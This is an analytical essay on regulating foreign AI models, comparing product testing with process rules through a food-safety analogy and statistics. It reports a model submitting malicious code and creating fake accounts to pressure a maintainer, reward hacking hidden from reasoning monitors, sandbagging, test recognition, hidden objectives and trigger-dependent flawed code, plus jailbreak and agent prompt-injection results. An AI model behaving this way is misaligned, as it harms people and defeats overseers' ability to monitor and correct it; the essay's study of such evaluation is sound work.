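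In practice the system has large gaps. The FDA was supposed to back it up with 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* found that the agency averaged 917 from 2018 to 2023. Perrone's *‘The agency just can’t achieve what is required’* (2026) reported 1,140 in the 2025 fiscal year. At that rate the FDA would need about 110 years to visit each of the roughly 125,000 foreign facilities once. Western Growers, an association of American farmers, argues in *A call for stronger FDA enforcement of imported produce at the border* that supplier verification is not protecting consumers as intended, and notes that 81 of the 361 food-related warning letters the FDA wrote between 2020 and 2025 went to importers. That number could equally reflect active enforcement, and the association's members compete with imports.

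An outbreak in the summer of 2026 exposed the weaknesses of both methods. Cyclospora made more than 12,000 people ill in 21 states (Vohnoutka, 2026, *Summer’s Produce Outbreaks Expose Gaps In FDA Oversight Of Imported Food*). The FDA linked the illness to iceberg lettuce from a Mexican farm belonging to Taylor Farms. In July it announced that it had found the parasite in a sample from the border, but it then had to retract the result. Its inspectors reached the farm in mid-August, about a month after the recall and for the first time since 2019. Perrone reports that the FDA remains confident the farm was the source, while Mexican authorities say they have found no contamination there.

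Brett Koonse argues in *A response to Bill Marler's Project 2027* (Food Safety News, 2026) that more inspections would not solve the problem, because a plant can pass inspection one week and fail to control a serious hazard the next. Koonse would rely more on capable foreign regulators, shared information and independent checks on both. That requires foreign governments to cooperate, which they may be less willing to do for AI than for food.

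A domestic company that sells access to a foreign model is the closest AI equivalent of a food importer. It may check very little. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Microsoft's documentation, which states that models the company does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety evaluation to the customer. These models include Chinese open-weight ones. A government could require such companies to obtain training records from the developer, as food importers obtain safety records from their suppliers. But a food importer can influence its supplier by threatening to stop buying. A company that has downloaded a free model may have little influence over the developer, which might barely be affected if the company stopped offering the model.

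The licence of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is one exception. It requires companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with its developer. A law could make supplying records a condition of that agreement, but it would not apply to people who run the model for themselves.

### What a clean result can establish

Food Safety Magazine describes product testing as the only way to judge the safety of food whose production history is unknown, but says such testing does not work very well.

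If a fraction p of the jars in a large batch are contaminated, a laboratory that tests one jar at random has a 1 − p chance of finding nothing wrong. If it tests n jars, and the result for one does not affect the chances for the next, these chances multiply, so the probability of missing the problem is (1 − p)^n. With 1% of jars contaminated and 60 tests, the laboratory has a 0.99^60, or about 55%, chance of finding no contamination and passing the batch.

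| Share of jars contaminated | Chance that 60 tests find nothing | Chance that 300 tests find nothing | Chance that 3,000 tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 74% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The same formula shows how to interpret a clean result. After n tests with no failures, a tester can set an upper limit on the true failure rate by finding the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. This is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. For small values of p, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean tests put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. The 95% means that the method would wrongly clear a batch with a higher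 rate no more than 5% of the time, not that this particular batch has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

The limits for space food illustrate how much food testing can use up. If a well-mixed batch had one salmonella cell in every 100 grams, a 10-gram sample would contain none about 90% of the time. The batch would usually pass, although an astronaut who ate 500 grams would swallow about five cells. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of finding the salmonella would have to test about 300 grams. At one cell per kilogram, the tester would need 3 kilograms.

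Commercial testers usually examine a far smaller share of a batch. Peterz's *The role of validation, verification and microbiological sampling* gives the example of 300 grams from a batch of 30,000 kilograms, or one part in 100,000. Bacteria also tend to grow in clumps, which random samples can miss, and laboratory methods are imperfect. Peterz concludes that a positive result is informative, but a negative result doesn't guarantee safety.

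### Applying the arithmetic to AI

Testing a model does not use it up, and every copy of the same weights is identical, so a tester does not have to check other copies for defects. But people can send a model an almost unlimited range of requests, and a tester can try only some of them.

Rare failures matter when a model is widely used. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests and receives ten million requests a day, it will do so about ten times a day. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen requests would miss the problem 99.9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million requests without a failure. The refusal test in China's GB/T 45654-2025 standard uses 300 questions, so even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at the same confidence level.

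A computer can send three million requests fairly cheaply, but people cannot read that many answers, so testers often use another model to grade them. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many requests to reach the same conclusion.

The formulas also assume the tests are independent, but AI tests often aren't, because their questions resemble one another. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests consists of 50 questions, each in 20 wordings. If the model treats every wording of a question alike, the tester has in effect run only 50 tests. Finding no failures then puts the failure rate below about 6%, not 0.3%. Most real tests fall between these extremes, and it is hard to tell where without studying how failures cluster.

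The other assumption is that the test requests are representative of those the model will receive in use, because a 3/n limit applies only to requests like those in the test. The test requests may come from a public collection of exam questions, while real users write in slang, upload long documents and ask about things the testers didn't think of.

Testing a sample of a model's responses gives hardly any protection against someone trying to make the model fail. Customers don't search a batch of sauce for the contaminated jars, but an attacker can try hundreds of wordings, find one that works and share it. A failure that is extremely rare among ordinary requests can then quickly become common.

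Testers can respond by searching for failures in the same way, which is often called red-teaming. A skilled red team will find problems that random requests would almost never reveal, and a confirmed failure is strong evidence however it was found. But when a search finds nothing, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the requests were not a random sample. The result depends on the searchers' skill and how long they tried.

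### The British and American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results on 23 July. The testers did not need to know how Moonshot had trained the model, although a White House adviser had accused the company of distilling one of Anthropic's models.

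One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The model earns credit for reaching milestones, from crashing V8 to reading and changing its memory and, finally, running any code the attacker chooses. The last milestone, called arbitrary code execution, is a full exploit and can give an attacker control of the target.

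The other part was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
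| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The ExploitBench score for the US models and GLM-5.2's count of full exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 produced no full exploits in 41 attempts, which suggests a success rate below about 7% on flaws of this kind. The difference between zero and an average of 20 is far too large to be chance. Kimi K3 might still succeed occasionally, though. All 41 flaws are also in one piece of software, so the result is a weaker guide to how it would do against an operating system or a bank's website.

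The network test is more concerning. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can carry out the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

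That rate would also make it hard for a regulator to enforce a ban on models that can complete such an attack. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so the regulator might pass Kimi K3 in one round of tests and fail the same model in the next. A workable rule would have to specify the number of attempts and the highest success rate allowed, and testers would need many more than ten attempts to apply it fairly.

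UK AISI and CAISI describe the evaluation as preliminary, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted at the time. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route for the attacker to use. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

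For the comparison with US models, the testers switched off the safeguards around those available only through their owners' servers, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions of those models still have safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses, especially once its weights are available.

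### Safeguards and political bias in Chinese models

Earlier, in September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI tested the models' safeguards with a common jailbreak, a way of presenting a request so that the safeguards fail. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

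The testers also built AI agents, which can use software and take actions for a user, and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading US models. In a simulated environment, agents that followed them sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

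Product testing is most useful in cases like this one, where failures were common, the testers knew what to look for, and sampling error was very unlikely to explain the gap. A government would learn more about R1-0528's resistance to jailbreaks from this test than from a description of its safety training.

CAISI, however, has an interest in the results. Its task came from a US government plan for AI leadership, and in the announcement the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the results proved American dominance. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests, an advantage over an evaluation based on confidential company records. Politics is a bigger problem than speed. According to a Just Security article whose author worked at the State Department at the time, CAISI tested the original DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed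 inside the government for months.

Later models have become more capable. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But capability tests do not show whether a model's safeguards have improved, and a regulator would have to test the safeguards again for each new version.

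CAISI also measured political bias. It asked models about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has a well-known position and counted how many of the party's claims their answers agreed with. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the claims in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. An official who tested it only in English would have concluded that it was largely uncensored and missed the higher rate for users who write in Chinese.

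A government must also decide what counts as a failure. China's standard penalises incitement to subvert state power, so some answers that CAISI would count as censorship may help a model pass the Chinese test. Both governments could measure the same behaviour accurately and still want opposite results. This weakens the argument that product rules are easier to apply across borders than process rules.

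### Failures that depend on unusual conditions

According to Just Security, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with a severe security flaw when the request mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive. The subject did not have to be relevant to the program.

Unlike the failures in the table above, this one isn't rare. Suppose that 20% of a model's programs normally contain a severe flaw and that a political reference in the request raises this to 30%. A tester who compared about 300 programs written with such a reference and 300 written without one would probably detect the difference, but would not find it even after a million programs if none of the requests included a political reference.

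It is also unclear why the model behaved this way. Someone might have intended it, or it might be a side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects. A buyer might reasonably respond differently to a side effect than to planned sabotage, but cannot tell which it is from the outputs alone. A developer could also train a model to behave well except under a condition that outsiders are unlikely to test.

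Just Security proposes testing standards that would apply equally to American and foreign models. They would cover jailbreaks, hijacked agents, hidden behaviour and political alignment, and a model that passed would count as safe. The proposal is sensible for jailbreaks, since CAISI has already shown that the tests can separate weak models from stronger ones. It is much less convincing for hidden behaviour, because a standard can list the conditions testers must try, but they will miss a failure that occurs only under some other condition. Once the list is public, a developer can also prepare for it.

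Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found to be increasingly common. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI then repeated the scenario with several models and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the results difficult to interpret.

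The newer models may have behaved better because Anthropic had made them safer, or because they took the scenario for a test, in which case they might attack more often in real use. Some evidence counts against a simple version of the second explanation. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, so its behaviour did not seem to depend much on whether the victim was real. The newer models might respond differently, however. A model's statements are also an unreliable measure of whether it recognises a test, because it might treat a situation as a test without saying so, or call a real situation a test out of habit.

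If a model can distinguish tests from real use, testers can no longer assume that their requests are representative, however many they send. Even a million tests without a failure would show only that the model rarely fails in tests. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or compare the results with records of how the model behaves for ordinary users. The foreign developer holds most of those records when people use the model through an API. If they download the model instead, any records are scattered across the machines of everyone who runs it.

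## When the meaning of a test depends on the training

Testers can reduce sampling error by sending a model more requests. But if two models give the same answers, and only one model's answers are credible because of how its developers trained it, more requests will not show which one.

### Leaked test questions

Many AI tests are published online with their answers, and developers collect training data from the web. A model trained on these tests can score well by recalling the answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

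Suppose a model has memorised the correct answers to a share m of a test's questions and can work out a fraction a of the rest. Its score is m + (1 − m)a. If it scores 80%, its real ability a is 80% if it memorised nothing, 60% if it memorised half the test, and 20% if it memorised three quarters. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart, because m depends on how the model was trained.

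In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, a model reads the code of open-source software and repairs real faults in it. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the written description of each fault, without the code, and asked which file needed fixing. The highest accuracy was 76%, compared with at most 53% for faults in projects outside the test. This suggests that the models remembered something, but it does not show how much of their usual scores came from memory. The projects in SWE-bench are popular, so a model could have learned where their files are without seeing the test. The models' developers could have learned more by searching the training data.

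A tester can avoid the problem by writing new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on about a thousand new problems written to match a popular public test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old test. A regulator with good private questions therefore doesn't need to rely on what the developer says about training. But new questions are expensive when only a few experts can write them, as with tests of knowledge about weapons. If the regulator tests a foreign model through an API, the questions pass through the developer's servers, so the regulator cannot be sure they stay secret.

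Testers who have to reuse questions need a specific assurance about the training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4, a far larger model. A developer who had searched the training data for exact copies of the questions could truthfully have reported finding none. A useful process rule would require the developer to disclose how it searched and whether the search included any examples generated by another model.

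### The Gemini reasoning penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that passes the grader's checks without solving the problem.

*CoT Monitoring*, earlier work from OpenAI, found that reading a model's reasoning can catch such shortcuts far better than watching only what the model does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers usually reward the final answer, so training shapes the reasoning only indirectly. The reasoning can therefore reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. This explanation assumes that nobody has rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself.

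Google broke this condition by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

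The model was apparently cheating more after this training, but a regulator who compared its reasoning from before and after would probably have concluded that it was cheating much less. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the number of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

The reasoning was still useful, since the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks. When a model writes that it is cheating, this is good evidence that it is, however it was trained. Silence is much weaker evidence that a model isn't cheating if the developer has penalised such statements, and only the developer knows whether it has.

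Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although it is only one comparison. The OpenAI researchers had earlier seen a similar effect when they deliberately penalised suspicious reasoning. A little of this training improved the model, but too much taught it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

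A process rule could forbid developers from rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning, or allow this but require them to disclose it to anyone who relies on the reasoning as evidence. Either rule would have to cover accidental cases. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so a statement of that policy would have been sincere but wrong about this run. A regulator would learn more from a record of what each grader could see at each stage of training than from a policy statement.

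Even that record might miss some cases. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier version. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. The researchers had not set out to penalise honest reasoning, so a rule that named only that practice would not have applied. OpenAI recommends studying how models reason about tests and oversight throughout training, because models may later stop writing this reasoning legibly. A regulator could do this only if the developer had kept earlier versions of the model.

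### How a preference for owls passes through numbers

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a paper in *Nature*, call this subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers tell a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
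2. They ask the teacher to produce sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Before this training the student answered "owl" about 12% of the time, and afterwards more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, or from teachers that preferred other animals, did not have this effect. The owl-preferring teacher's numbers also had no effect when the researchers put them in the student's prompt instead of training on them, so the student was not just reading a coded message.

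A more worrying version began with a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure computer code. Such training can make a model misaligned well beyond programming, for instance by making it recommend violence. The researchers again collected number sequences and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored", roughly ten times the rate for students of aligned teachers. When the training data was the teacher's reasoning on school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned.

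The effect depended on the two models sharing a starting point. Training Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not transfer a preference, and preferences did not transfer between most pairs of different GPT models either. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were reportedly developed from the same earlier model.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. In a simple version, teacher and student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs on any set of inputs then change by about Jd, where J is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each weight. The student has not yet been trained, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by the same amount. If the student is trained to reduce the squared difference, its first step moves its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product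 of this step with d is proportional to dᵀJᵀJd, the squared length of Jd, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about, unless Jd is zero. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers a single small step by a teacher whose own weights have changed. The owl teacher had only received an instruction, so the theorem doesn't fully explain that experiment. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) adds that the mechanism is still unclear and that traits such as a favourite animal are simple.

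Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small correction to the model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In Qwen2.5, a preference for cats transferred best with one size of correction, and a preference for eagles with a much larger one. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They could not check this for the OpenAI models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

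The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt, but in only 0.9% when given Qwen's usual prompt. Accidental transfer is therefore less of a worry, since a developer would rarely recreate the right conditions by chance. But testing becomes harder, because an outsider would naturally use Qwen's usual prompt and miss a preference that someone who knew the training prompt would find at once.

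### Transfer between model families

Later work produced a related effect between unrelated models. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers told Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer ordinary questions briefly while putting a love of one subject into its answers. The five subjects were Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin and Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed answers that matched any of about a hundred patterns for each subject. They then told GPT-5-mini about the subject and the trick, had it check every remaining answer three times, and threw out any answer it flagged even once.

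Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining text began to name the subject when asked for a favourite leader, place or religion, while models trained on clean text did not. Sometimes the models came to prefer a related subject instead. The Stalin data produced a preference for Lenin, and the Catholic data produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy.

The researchers accept that this is not strictly subliminal, because words can carry associations that number sequences lack. In the Catholic data, for instance, Gemma compared homework to "a thorny crown". A commenter explained the method to Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it samples of the data with the most obvious examples removed. Claude identified New York and the United Kingdom, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed the other two. A strong model can therefore catch some of these cases by reading the training data, but an importing country usually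 doesn't have that data.

Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine "not just behaviour, but the origins of models and training data". Their results support this less directly than they may appear to. They found the student's preference for owls by asking it about animals, and they needed only eight ordinary prompts to reveal its misalignment. Knowing the student's history helped mainly because the researchers then knew what to ask. That knowledge matters much more for a trait that appears only under unusual conditions than for one that appears in a tenth of all answers.

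The experiments pose at least as big a problem for some process rules. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account, reports that neither AI classifiers nor people reading the data could reliably find the hidden traits. China's GB/T 45654-2025 standard has assessors read samples of training data for unacceptable content, and they would see nothing wrong with a list of numbers. A record of which model generated the numbers would be more useful, because a regulator could then test that model too and check the student for any faults found.

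### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that compared what investigators could discover with different kinds of access. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about mistakes in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such mistake was to give high scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the mistakes. It also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

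Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, failed to discover it.

With the weights, investigators could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret, to see that the model was processing ideas about reward models when the conversation was about something else. With the training data, they could search for an explanation of a strange habit. Chocolate in an odd recipe may seem like a harmless quirk, but an investigator who reads in a training document that reward models favor chocolate can connect it to dozens of other quirks.

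Four teams are too few to show how much access matters, and the team without the weights also lacked the data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. It probably also exaggerates the value of training data, because the researchers had planted documents that nearly stated the objective. A real model might acquire a bad aim from rewards, without any document that describes it.

### Better tests and interpretability

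An opponent of process rules could reply that these are problems with today's tests. Fresh questions already solve much of the contamination problem. Cheng mentions a benchmark called CoTControl, which measures how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. A regulator could use such a test to judge how much to infer when a model's reasoning doesn't mention something, without asking how the developer trained the model. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, helped to expose the hidden objective, and might one day expose such objectives without the training data.

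This reply is right about the direction of research, but tests are often developed only after a model is released. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning on CoTControl than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist. Until such a test exists, a regulator who knew about the training would at least know which results to distrust.

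Better methods also have to work on models that hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team could not reliably identify those models from their answers, their internal activity or the effects of further training. Further training on a single correct demonstration did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too. This may be good enough for a product rule that limits dangerous capabilities, because the regulator needs to know the most a model can do, not whether it was hiding it.

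Interpretability often depends on information about how a model was made. Nief and colleagues traced the preference for particular animals to the model's handling of the word "Qwen" in its prompt, but they had the model from before the fine-tuning and could switch the changes on and off. A regulator with only the finished weights would not know which changes to examine. Researchers also need models with known histories, like Anthropic's, to test whether an interpretability method works.

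For open-weight models, these methods may eventually make much of the developer's account unnecessary. They are less useful for a foreign API, where the regulator has no weights to examine. There, a few specific disclosures, such as whether a grader ever saw the reasoning, would take the developer little effort and would let testers know how to interpret their results. These disclosures would help most with honest developers, including those who made a mistake as Google did. A developer who wanted to deceive the regulator could give false answers.

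## Working out what data a finished model was trained on

A regulator who suspects a developer of lying about its training data can try to check the model itself, because training leaves traces of the data in the weights. Some of these traces can show that a particular book was in the data, but it is much harder to show that a book was absent.

### Membership inference

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The loss is lower when the model predicts the text better. If a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss on the phrase is about 1.04. If it gives each token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

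Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so a text with a low loss is more likely to have been one of them. Membership inference uses such clues to judge whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) credits to Yeom and colleagues, classifies any text whose loss is below a set threshold as training data. Anyone can calculate the loss if the weights are open, but a tester with only API access needs the developer to supply the probabilities the model assigns to the text.

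A model's loss on a text depends on how predictable the text is, as well as on whether the model trained on it. A standard rental contract will have a low loss in almost any model, while an unusual poem may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. Stronger tests therefore compare the suspect model's loss with that of a reference model that did not train on the text. If both models predict the contract well, its low loss is not evidence that the suspect model trained on it. If the suspect model predicts it much better than the reference model, the developer may have used it.

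### How false positives ruin an accusation

The true positive rate is the share of texts in the training data that a test flags as training data. The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that it flags. A stricter threshold for flagging a text lowers both rates.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At a false positive rate of 1%, the paper's main test detected 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once. Suppose an investigator applies this test to 100,000 documents, 200 of which the developer used once. The test would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag 998 of the other 99,800, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be ones the developer hadn't used.

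| Documents used, out of 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

Even a test that found all 200 used documents would be wrong about five out of every six documents it flagged if its false positive rate stayed the same. An author who already has good reason to be suspicious is closer to the bottom row of the table, where a fifth of the flags are still wrong.

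### Large-scale tests on language models

Early membership tests on large language models often did little better than guessing, and it was unclear whether stronger tests would do better. The strongest tests need many reference models, which are expensive to train. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They used over 50 million samples of web text, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier work. For each text, their test compared the suspect model's loss with the losses of models trained with and without it.

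The test's score is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under ordinary training conditions the score stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repeated training on the same data made detection easier. For a model with 140 million weights, going through the data ten times raised the score from 0.573 to 0.797.

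Hayes and colleagues also trained 127 copies of one model on identical data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the examples. The test's overall score was about the same for every copy, but at a false positive rate of 2%, its verdicts on about 18% of the training texts varied so much between copies that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Even when the test correctly identified one of these texts as training data, it might not have done so if the examples had come in a different order.

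Results are similar for newer and larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the best score was 0.68. Two tests reached it, including one of the oldest and simplest, which compares a text's loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on purpose-built sets of mathematics problems, but only 0.59 on other material. A regulator might therefore be able to confirm that a developer trained on a particular set of exercises, but learn little about the developer's use of news articles.

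Fine-tuning data can also be easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a method that detected 66.3% of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-2, at a false positive rate of 1%. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so the figure may not apply to current ones. If the pattern does hold for them, a regulator could learn more about the data a domestic company added to a foreign model than about the data the model's original developer used.

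### Testing a whole collection

Banaei and colleagues had a better reference model than any real investigator is likely to have. They repeated the official 50-billion-token stage near the end of OLMo 2 1B's training, using the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of it with their own documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, choosing one document from each pair at random. Their reference was the Allen Institute's own version of the model, which had not trained on either document in any pair.

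Even so, their main test caught only 3.8% of documents used once. Allowing for the random noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the main test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but less than 6% of scientific papers. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6% of documents.

The test again worked much better on text that was repeated in the training data. It detected 14% of papers that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Popular works, which many websites copy, are therefore easier to detect than obscure ones.

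An investigator can get much stronger evidence by combining many documents. On average, the document used in training gained 0.71 standard deviations more than its unused partner. Averaging n pairs divides the noise by √n, so with 13 pairs the expected difference is 0.71 × √13 ≈ 2.6 times the noise. This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting that the developer used the collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier published version of the model as the reference.

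These figures depend on having comparable unused documents. The added data was mostly scientific papers, and the model became better at predicting other papers it had never trained on. This indirect improvement was nearly twice as large as the improvement from training on a paper itself. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test misclassified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would not remove this error. Shi and colleagues also found that poorly matched texts could shift a test's score by up to 0.42, in either direction.

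### The missing comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser in a real dispute usually cannot make a fair comparison. To measure the test's false positive rate, the accuser would have to train models without the disputed text and see how often the test still flags it. But the accuser does not know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and could rarely afford the computing power. Banaei and colleagues could make the comparison because the Allen Institute had published its data, method and models.

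One of several substitutes researchers have tried is to compare the disputed text with texts published after the developer finished collecting data, which cannot have been in the training data. But an article from 2023 mentions people and events that an article from 2016 could not, so a model may predict the older article better even if it trained on neither.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but doesn't show whether older works were in the training data. The stated date may also be inaccurate. If the developer copied a newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, articles from the final month were not in the data, even though thousands of earlier ones were.

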